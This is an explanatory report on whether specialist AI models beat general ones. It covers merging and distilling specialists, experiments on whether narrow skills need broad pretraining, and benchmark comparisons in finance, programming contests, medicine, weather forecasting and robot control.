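Two controlled experiments compared distillation with the alternatives. The table shows the percentage of the specialists' improvement that each combined model kept. Ma and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter model and averaged the percentages for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used a 3-billion-parameter model and calculated the percentage from the total score on mathematics, programming and instruction following.

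| Method | Ma and colleagues, 30B | Gao and colleagues, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning in sequence | 78% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 88% | 49% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 94% | 36% |
| Multi-teacher distillation, corrected | – | 83% |

Distillation ranked first in one experiment and nearly last in the other. Gao and colleagues found little conflict between the teachers, which strongly disagreed on only 0.62% of tokens. Ignoring the tokens with the most disagreement made the student worse.

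They traced the problem mainly to training being divided unevenly between domains. Answers in mathematics and programming averaged about 10,500 tokens, while answers to instructions averaged only 409. Every token counted equally, so instructions made up 20% of the questions but received only 1% of the weight. The corrected version first weighted each domain equally, then shifted weight toward the domains where the student was furthest behind. It also updated the scores more often as the student changed. Ma and colleagues had averaged the loss within each answer, which put short answers at less of a disadvantage. This and model size may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

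When Gao and colleagues distilled each specialist into its own student, the three students together kept 88% of the improvement. The corrected combined model kept 83%, so putting all three skills in one network lost only 5 percentage points more. Most of the loss came from distillation itself.

### Skills outside the training tasks

A model distilled from specialists can score well on their tasks and still get worse on other tests. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled teachers into a model with 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems that were mostly easier than the hardest tests. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' average scores on tests similar to the training problems. On harder mathematics tests, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from.

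Some of that loss came from the teachers, most of which had also become worse at the harder tests. The researchers had defined the harder tests as those on which these teachers fell behind, which makes a loss there more likely. But students of a stronger outside teacher, with 32 billion parameters, still scored 3.7% below their starting point. Combining a stronger teacher with broader training data removed the loss in these experiments.

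A student can also learn several specialists' skills without getting better at using them together, so it may be less general than its separate skills suggest. After distillation in programming and in reading long documents, the student improved on separate tests of each. On programming tasks that involved long documents, it did about as well as before distillation and worse than either teacher.

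### Does internal specialisation mean that generality fails?

Internal specialisation can be read as evidence for specialisation more broadly. If a single network could learn everything well, developers would not need to train specialists or divide the network into experts. This reading supports the broader case made by Goldfeder and others. On another reading, internal specialisation is how one product becomes general. Both readings fit the fact that separation often helps, but they lead to different expectations about the finished system.

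If generality fails, a buyer who needs only one skill should do clearly better with a specialist, and developers should have good reason to sell specialists separately. If specialisation is a route to generality, the combined model should be about as good as the specialists, which should mostly remain a stage in its production. MiMo's results on most tests support the view that specialisation is a route to generality, although a buyer who cared only about web search would have preferred the specialist. Its developers also propose starting each new generation of specialists from the previous combined model.

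The readings also differ on running costs. On the first reading, an owner should be able to save money by loading only the part a task needs. That would work with X-MOD, where each language has its own module. It would not work well with a typical mixture of experts, because successive tokens use different experts in every layer. Someone who used MiMo only for mathematics would still have to store nearly all of its 309 billion parameters, even though each token uses only 15 billion of them. A distilled model has no separate specialist parts to load.

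If the first reading is right, someone who wants to restrict what a system can do should be able to remove a skill by removing a part. If the second is right, skills depend on shared weights, so restrictions will have to cover the whole system, for example by controlling who can use it or which requests it will answer. Zhu and colleagues' merged model offers some support for the first reading. When they left out the changes from one specialist, accuracy on that specialist's task fell by 7.1 points on average, while accuracy on the other tasks rose slightly. But the skill only fell back to roughly the level of the original model, which could already solve 82% of the mathematics problems, so removing a specialist's changes leaves in place whatever the general model had learned before.

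## Does a strong narrow skill need broad training?

Some narrow skills are very hard to learn without also training on the simpler skills that make them up. If most valuable skills were like this, interference alone could not favor narrow systems, because a developer who trained on a single task to avoid it would never get a strong specialist. The clearest example comes from an artificial task, and the dependence is less consistent in real domains. Competitive programming benefits from mathematical training data, for example, but removing medical data hardly affects performance in most other subjects.

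### A task that networks learn only with its parts

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to compute the parity of certain bits in a string of zeros and ones. The parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones, and 0 otherwise.

Each string consists of control bits followed by task bits. Every control bit has its own fixed set of task bits, which the network has to discover. If one control bit is on, the task is simple, and the answer is the parity of that bit's set. If several are on, the task is composite, and the answer is the parity of all their sets together.

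Suppose there are two control bits, A and B, and the six task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1. A's set is the first and fourth task bits, and B's is the second and sixth.

| Control bits that are on | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The composite answer is also the parity of the two simple answers, 0 and 1. So a network that can do both simple tasks only has to combine their results.

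The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits in each set, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. When the training data contained the four simple tasks and the composite one in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion.

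Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than guessing. The last bit can always reverse the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Networks do not try the sets one by one, but the numbers give an idea of how much easier the simple tasks are. After learning them, a network needs only the parity of four values to solve the composite task.

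If this explanation is right, networks with two hidden layers should have an advantage, because they can work out the simple parities in one layer and combine them in the next. They did learn much faster than networks with one hidden layer. Only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task, and widening that layer to match the two-layer networks' number of weights did not help. But even the networks with one hidden layer did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so the broader data also helps in some way other than letting one layer combine the answers of another.

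This benefit also differs from the one in the pooling example, where other tasks helped because data were scarce. Here composite examples were unlimited, and 2 billion were not enough.

However, all four extra tasks in this experiment were parts of the composite task, so a developer could train a specialist on only those five tasks. In practice, nobody has a complete list of the parts of a skill such as programming, and a broad collection of data may be the easiest way to include them.

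Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also point out that in some real domains, models train well on data from that domain alone. Self-driving cars, for instance, do not have to learn from a large body of text as language models do.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models, though again on a single artificial arithmetic task. Two models with 86 million parameters were pretrained, one on code and the other on web text, and then given the same 800 steps of mathematical training. The model pretrained on code then answered 130 of 200 questions correctly, and the model pretrained on web text answered 26. The narrow data still mattered, because both models scored zero when the researchers removed the worked examples from a later stretch of training.

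### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could train a broad network and then keep only the part that performs the skill. The most direct way is pruning, which deletes neurons, the individual units of the network, starting with those that affect the skill least.

Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two separate composite parity tasks, one wanted and one unwanted. Accuracy on the wanted task dropped quickly as they removed neurons, but a little more training on that task restored much of the loss. They then pruned as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task to 98% accuracy. In many of these networks, a little training also brought back part of the unwanted skill. The two skills shared some neurons, so completely removing one skill would have damaged the other. The amount of overlap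 varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks the unwanted skill was permanently removed.

Additional training before pruning can separate the skills. The researchers continued training on the wanted task and added a penalty called the group lasso, which is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Two neurons with lengths 3 and 4 have a penalty of 7, while a single neuron of length 5 has a penalty of 5, although the squares of the weights add up to 25 in both cases. The penalty therefore favors concentrating a skill in a few neurons and shrinking the others to zero. In the network they describe in detail, the researchers could then prune more heavily, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning.

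They also compared pruning with distilling a small specialist from a larger model and training one from scratch. In one test, the specialist had to recognize only the even digits in a standard set of handwritten numerals. The broad network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognized all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. For a given number of neurons, pruning needed fewer examples than either alternative to reach 97% on the even digits. It could also produce smaller networks, since the alternatives did not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

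The other test was predicting Python code. The researchers pruned the general model Llama-3.2-1B and retrained what was left on Python. For a given size and amount of Python data, this worked much better than training from scratch or distilling from an 8-billion-parameter model. But part of pruning's advantage comes from starting with a trained network, since the distilled models started from random weights and the comparison doesn't count the data used to pretrain Llama.

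Another result supports that reading. After enough retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python. Llama apparently has no distinct group of Python neurons to isolate, so a pruned model's skill may come from a good starting point spread across the whole network. The researchers did not test their pruned models on other tasks, so the models may have kept other abilities. They also used a simple pruning method, and a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

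A developer could instead plan for removal from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers knowledge of a chosen subject into designated parts of the network, which the developer then removes. In models trained on Wikipedia, for the same loss of other knowledge, the method removed knowledge of biology or military topics more thoroughly than filtering the articles did. It also made training less efficient and left the models somewhat worse at the subjects they were supposed to keep.

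### Do reasoning skills help each other?

Experiments on real tasks more often measure whether other training helps a skill than whether the skill needs it. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual tasks and games for training models that take images as input. They trained each model on one category of task with reinforcement learning, then tested it on tasks it had not practiced, drawn from all six categories. The table shows how much each model's score, out of 100, changed after this training.

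| Trained on | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

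Most of the effects are positive. On algorithms, graphs and logic, the model trained on the category itself improved less than some models trained on other categories. The main exception is training on geometry, which improved logic and cognition but made the model worse at algorithms, graphs and especially puzzles. Meng and colleagues suggest that geometry tasks teach the model to read one number off the picture, which fails on tasks that need several steps.

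They conclude that broad training transfers and narrow training can hurt. They score each training category by adding up the gains it produces across all categories, which puts cognition first with 33.1 and geometry last with 17.1. This total includes the gain in the training category itself. Without that gain, algorithms come first with 27.8, cognition falls to fifth with 16.4, and geometry stays last with 10.5. Cognition and geometry also have the fewest tasks, ten and eight, while the other categories have 17 to 23, so the corrected ranking fits the conclusion better than the original, although six categories are too few to be sure. Nearly every model improved a lot at cognition and logic, so some of the gain may come from learning how to answer such questions at all.

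Games that take many moves showed less transfer. In Minesweeper, the model trained on that game scored 42.4 and no other model scored above 7.6. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, the model trained on it scored 31.8 and the others scored at most 15.1. Training on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a frozen lake while avoiding holes, made the model slightly worse at the number game 2048.

Skill at text-based logic puzzles also depends heavily on training on such puzzles. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about who is lying, and its accuracy on them rose from 18% to 94%. Training on mathematics instead raised it to 27% at most. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar gap, with about 97% accuracy on logic after logic training and roughly 30% after training on most other domains. This is probably because such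 puzzles are rare in pretraining data.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, however, practice on the puzzles raised the same model's score on a standard mathematics test from 56% to 68%. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a paper on a collection of text-based tasks, reports that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the model learned little about the games themselves.

Training a model on mathematics can make it worse at programming, and training it on code can make it worse at mathematics. When Li and colleagues trained their model on one set of mathematics problems, its average programming score fell from 67% to 61%, and with another set it fell to 30%. A version that had already learned to follow instructions lost only 2 to 7 points. Code training lowered the first version's mathematics score but raised that of the instruction-following version. Part of the harm came from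 formatting, because the first version picked up the rigid layout of the code data, which made its answers to other questions hard to extract.

Results also differ between model families. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and its score on a programming test rose from 30% to 41%. After supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, the score was 22%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether such training teaches new reasoning or brings out what the base model could already do. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained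 model's answers used an approach missing from 16 attempts by the base model.

All these models had broad pretraining before their narrow training. The experiments therefore show what a general model gains or loses from training on one skill, but not whether the skill could have developed without that pretraining.

### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

A more direct test is to remove one subject from the pretraining data and see how much worse the model does on other subjects. If it does only slightly worse on one of them, that subject depends little on the one removed.

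Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, removed code or mathematics from a collection of 10 trillion tokens and used other data to keep the total amount of training fixed. The model trained with code scored 14% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the model trained without it. Nearly all the harm was on difficult tests rather than school-level problems. Mathematical data raised scores on two competitive programming tests by 37% and 11%, but lowered them by 17% on a test of predicting what a program does.

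Competitive programming seems to benefit from training on mathematics, while hard mathematics does not seem to need training on standalone programs. However, the researchers removed only pure code and kept text that mixes code with explanations. They argue that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from this mixed text. Because the total amount of training data was fixed, the model without code also saw more mathematics, so the 14% includes the benefit of that extra training.

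A small amount of code may still help. In *MegaMath* (2025), which presents a large collection of mathematical text, a mixture with 20% code raised the average score on step-by-step mathematics from 19.0 to 19.5, while one-third code lowered it to 16.4. When the model could answer by writing a program, every proportion of code tested helped.

Broad text may matter more than text about code or mathematics. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on several collections of text, leaving out one at a time. Dropping FineWeb-Edu, a broad selection of educational web pages, did the most damage to code, mathematics and general knowledge alike. But the code and mathematics measures included some general scientific and educational prose, so part of the damage may have been to how well the models handle ordinary prose.

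Removing a factual subject does much less harm to a model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It got slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences or at non-scientific subjects. The loss in biology may not mean that biology depends on medicine, because a filter for medical text also removes some biological text.

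Such a filter becomes more effective as models grow. With the strictest filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. General training evidently did not make up well for the missing medical text.

### How much of a skill comes from the rest of the data?

In some domains, models can learn a surprising amount about a skill from data that doesn't include it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games in which nobody is ever in check. They then tested the models on positions with the king in check, where a player must respond to the threat. The models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for models with full training.

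Such models lacked the rule that they had to respond to check. Another chess model read games with checks but never trained on predicting the replies. It gave about half its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, while a fully trained model gave them 2%. When the researchers restored the replies to the training of several such models, the models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data a new model needs, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted training.

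To test whether trained models simply learn anything quickly, the researchers scrambled the rule by assigning a different, fixed move label to each correct reply. New models learned the scrambled rule about as easily as the real one, but the already trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for it as for the real rule. Part of their advantage was therefore specific to the real rule, but they also seem to have learned the scrambled one with much less data than new models needed.

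The same thing happened with a whole programming language. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, while an unfiltered model reached 76%. After they restored the documents, the model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the training data that the unfiltered model had used to reach the same accuracy. At first only 18% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13% of the original run, 37% of its programs compiled, while the unfiltered model's rate was 41%.

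In general, the more progress a model had made on the rest of its data, the less training it needed to learn the withheld skill. A broad model can therefore be turned into a specialist with relatively little extra training. Data filtering is also less reliable as a permanent limit on what a model can do, because the missing skill becomes easier to add as the model improves.

### Which skills need breadth?

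The chess models were trained only on chess games. They learned most of how to answer a check from the variety within chess, much as the parity networks needed only the parts of their own task. The same researchers trained models on molecular formulas alone, and those models also learned well. Domains with plenty of data and clear rules, like these, do not appear to need training data from outside.

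Competitive programming appears to need at least some mathematics, and both probably need a broad base of ordinary text, since problems and explanations are written in words. The evidence for that base is limited, because no experiment here trained a strong programming model on code alone. Logic puzzles need their own practice, but the models that mastered them started with general pretraining, so it is unknown whether that pretraining was necessary. Each factual subject needs its own text, and most seem to need little text from other subjects.

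Experiments that remove one subject at a time could miss a larger dependence on broad training. A model trained without medical text can still learn what a cause or an exception is from law, cooking or car repair. Removing any one of these subjects may do no harm, but removing all of them could. A specialist trained from scratch lacks almost every subject outside its own, and neither the medical experiment nor the ones with code and mathematics tested that condition.

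Michaud and colleagues link this uncertainty to what general ability consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to extract a strong specialist from it. If its abilities come from one shared method of thinking, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to build. The chess and medical results fit the first view fairly well, and the transfer between puzzles and mathematics fits the second.

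When a skill does need breadth, a developer can train one general model and build many specialists from it. This advantage may not last where narrow data are abundant, as with the single-language models that eventually overtook fine-tuned multilingual ones. Elsewhere, building a narrow system takes the fewest resources when the developer starts from a broad one, but pruning or fine-tuning does not guarantee a narrow result.

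## Do specialist models still beat general ones?

General models have overtaken specialists at many reading and reasoning tasks, including programming contests and answering questions about financial reports. Specialists still lead in weather forecasting and in some repetitive document work. The evidence in medicine conflicts. General models did not take the lead in one major robot control ranking until late 2026.

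One hypothesis is that specialist models keep their lead over general ones when their data have little in common with text, or when the model must be small, for example to keep costs down or to run on a robot. General models learn largely from text, and the strongest are large. If the hypothesis is right, general models should overtake specialist models in finance but not in weather forecasting.

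Developers can train a specialist model from scratch, as Bloomberg did for finance, or train a general model further, as OpenAI did for programming contests. A general model can also use a specialist as a tool, for example by running a chess engine, in which case much of the performance comes from the specialist.

Most comparisons of finished systems involve models that differ in size, data or computation. Gato and its Atari specialist at least had the same size and design. A comparison of unequal systems can help a buyer choose between them, but if the general model wins, breadth may not be the reason.

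### Finance

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on general text and 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as news and company filings. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4 and other models. The table includes OPT, a general model somewhat larger than BloombergGPT. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones.

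| Task | BloombergGPT | OPT (66 billion parameters) | GPT-4 | Best model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 49 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone toward a particular subject | 75 | 52 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines | 82 | 79 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 43 | 28 | 76 | 61 |

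BloombergGPT beat OPT, a model of roughly equal size, on all five tasks. This suggests that training on financial data helped, although the two models also differed in other ways. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that greater size may explain GPT-4's lead, but OpenAI has not published the model's size or training data.

The models in the last column were much smaller, and each had trained on labeled examples of its task. They clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines and names. The best at finding names was a conditional random field, an older statistical method, trained on similar agreements. When the same method was trained on general text instead, its score fell from 83 to 17.

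*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were closer in size. It tested how well they found errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. Some errors were simple, such as an impossible date, while others required checking a claim against a table elsewhere in the document.

| Model | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 9.9 |
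| Fin-R1 | Financial, 7 billion parameters | 3.2 |
| Dianjin-R1-7B | Financial, built from Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | Newer general model | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | Newer general model | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | General | 48.3 |
| Human experts | – | 63.6 |

Financial training improved one model, but moving to a newer general model of similar size helped far more, mainly because the newer model could reason before answering. GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage, since He and colleagues used it to create the errors and to check that they were suitable. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its score is weak evidence of how well the best general models would do.

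Training on the error-finding task itself worked better than training on finance in general, and raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a larger general model, by 10.7 points. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where financial training greatly improved performance on simple tasks such as classification but still left models behind the best general ones on complex reasoning.

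Developers of specialist models can freely retrain only models with public weights, and the best of these are weaker than the best private models. On 321 questions from Japanese financial certification exams, *JFinBench* (2026) found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 12 percentage points below Claude Fable 5. Both are general models, so a specialist built from Kimi would have to gain more than 12 points to beat Claude.

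For complex financial work, it may now be more useful to compare general models with human experts than with models specialized for finance. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), experts averaged 77.2% on financial modeling tasks and GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9%. The experts took about 18 hours per task and GPT-5.4 took about an hour. OpenAI has released stronger models since then.

### Programming contests

OpenAI built a specialist model, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI started from its general reasoning model o1, trained it further on programming problems by reinforcement learning, and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate programs. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with o1 and with o3, the general model that followed. The table shows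 their ratings on simulated contests from the website CodeForces.

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating, but only 134 of them came from the extra training. The rest came from the selection procedure, which relied on engineers' knowledge of this kind of contest. o3 did better than the specialised o1 without using that procedure.

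At the Olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it about the middle of the field and below the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. For each problem, o3 produced about a thousand candidate programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had involved the most computation. o1-ioi had produced 10,000 candidates for each part of a problem.

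During training, o3 developed its own method of checking solutions. For some problems, it wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. This partly replaced the procedure engineers had designed for o1-ioi.

The comparison favored o3, which had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi. The version of o3 that attempted the Olympiad problems also had newer training data. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't show that general training teaches programming better than programming practice does, but it shows how soon a fine-tuned specialist can become obsolete when its developer has a stronger general model in development. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was presenting a general model as the state of the art in software engineering.

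### Medicine

In medicine, a prompting method called Medprompt enabled a general model to match or beat medically fine-tuned ones on standard tests without changing its weights, according to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*. Medprompt put relevant worked examples in the prompt, had the model reason step by step, and combined the answers it gave when the options were shuffled into different orders. *OpenMedLM* reported that prompting could also outperform medical fine-tuning in openly available models.

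Fine-tuned models do not consistently beat general models of the same size either. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, on questions that required critical reading of research articles. The only significant difference was between II-Medical-8B and its base model, Qwen3-8B. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test on HIV care, Google's MedGemma often ranked second, but the other medically tuned models did not beat general ones.

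The largest general models are well ahead of smaller specialist ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on clinical cases, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, far above the best medical model. MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, about the same as Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. *LiveMedBench* takes this as a sign that medical training helps small models, but both scores are so low that their similarity is weak evidence.

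Physicians mostly use finished products, which combine a model with search and selected sources. The best known is OpenEvidence, a specialist tool for clinicians. Two studies compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, found that general models did better than specialist clinical tools. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly, while the clinical tool OpenEvidence answered 89.6%. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on questions from practicing physicians. One reviewer objected in the journal's *Peer Review File* that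 flaws in the design undermined these conclusions, but accepted that general models may well score highly on standard tests.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The 620 main questions came from physicians who used OpenEvidence. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

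| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, but outside researchers analyzed the results. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Its users may also ask it the kinds of questions it handles best. To check this, Feng and colleagues added 187 questions from HealthBench, a public test. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but its score fell to +14.1.

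The health conversations on which general models had beaten OpenEvidence also came from HealthBench, so the choice of questions cannot fully explain the disagreement. The grading method probably contributed. An answer scored against fixed criteria earns credit for including expected points, while a physician comparing two answers may care more about whether the advice is usable. Answer length also mattered, since GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer and longer answers tended to receive better accuracy ratings.

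Neither study isolates the effect of specialist training. OpenEvidence's largest lead was in source quality (+38.8), so good retrieval may have contributed as much as the model did. The general models could search the web but were given little instruction tailored to medicine.

A specialist also scored higher in a smaller study. Experts gave *GastroGPT*, a model customized for gastroenterology, an average of 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. In an article on the dispute over OpenEvidence, Spichak writes that independent evaluations are scarce and that there is little evidence on whether either type of system improves patients' health.

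### Proteins, chess and weather

Protein structure and chess are the classic examples of specialist success. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape after training on known structures and related protein sequences. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, searches millions of positions per second and evaluates them with a small neural network. Both were far ahead of general language models in 2025, but that comparison predates the current general models. A general model with access to either program can run it and report the result, which makes the general model more useful, but it still relies on the specialist.

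Some recent evidence for specialists comes from weather forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model can also generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm.

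When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head toward southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and that the storm came ashore there.

These comparisons test a specialist AI model against earlier forecasting methods, including physical simulations of the atmosphere, rather than against a general language model. They show that the specialist forecasts very well, but not that a general model couldn't learn to do the same. A chatbot can fetch and explain a hurricane forecast, but the weather model produces it.

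DeepMind's model is also broader than a hurricane specialist. Ferran Alet, who leads the company's cyclone work, told AFP that Google forecasts hurricanes with the same model it uses for everyday weather. Like the chess models in the previous section, the weather model is narrow compared with a language model but can learn from the variety within its domain.

### Robot control

Specialist models should have an advantage in robot control, because movements and forces have little in common with text and a robot often has to react within a fraction of a second. The evidence still fitted that expectation in mid-2026. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had general models directly control a simulated robot arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model succeeded 5.5% of the time.

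General models did much better when they supervised a specialist, a pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. But the specialist did even better on its own. Supervision helped mainly on tasks the specialist could not do alone.

General models then improved quickly. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which briefly topped a robot-control benchmark called RoboDojo. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra beat specialised robot models and could specify the gripper's positions directly. But it paused for seconds between movements and was far too large to run on a robot.

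A test in October gave a more mixed result. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元 (*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*), four general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialist called Paimon on complex movements such as opening doors and pouring.

By late November, general models held the top two places in an index that combines several robot benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground, which runs the index, gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of GPT-6.2 Astra outscoring π0, the leading robot model of October 2024 (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026).

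In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid robot, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, playing a toy piano and watering plants. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

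The results varied greatly by task. GPT-6.2 Astra got perfect scores on the piano, abacus and conveyor belt tasks. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Artificial Analysis set out to test language models, so the scores do not show how a specialist would have done.

Progress on physical robots was also rapid. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from 量子位, another Chinese technology outlet, describes 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

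Coding ability explains part of general models' rapid improvement, since these models control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra's index rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of winning. Playground suspects that the leading companies have begun training their models specifically on robot control, though its data cannot confirm this. If so, text alone does not explain how general models overtook the specialists, because developers also added the robot-control data that these already strong models lacked.

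The general models are still slow and expensive. On the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, the best one fully completed about one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground estimates that if progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the model would complete nine in ten, in three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Even three minutes per task would be too slow for work that needs quick reactions, where a small model running on the robot has a clear advantage.

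### Small specialists for repetitive work

Cost matters most when a company repeats the same task millions of times. *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, a white paper from Cambridge's business school by Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, tested a small model that sorts regulatory documents into categories. The model came from their own project, RegGenome, so they had an interest in the result.

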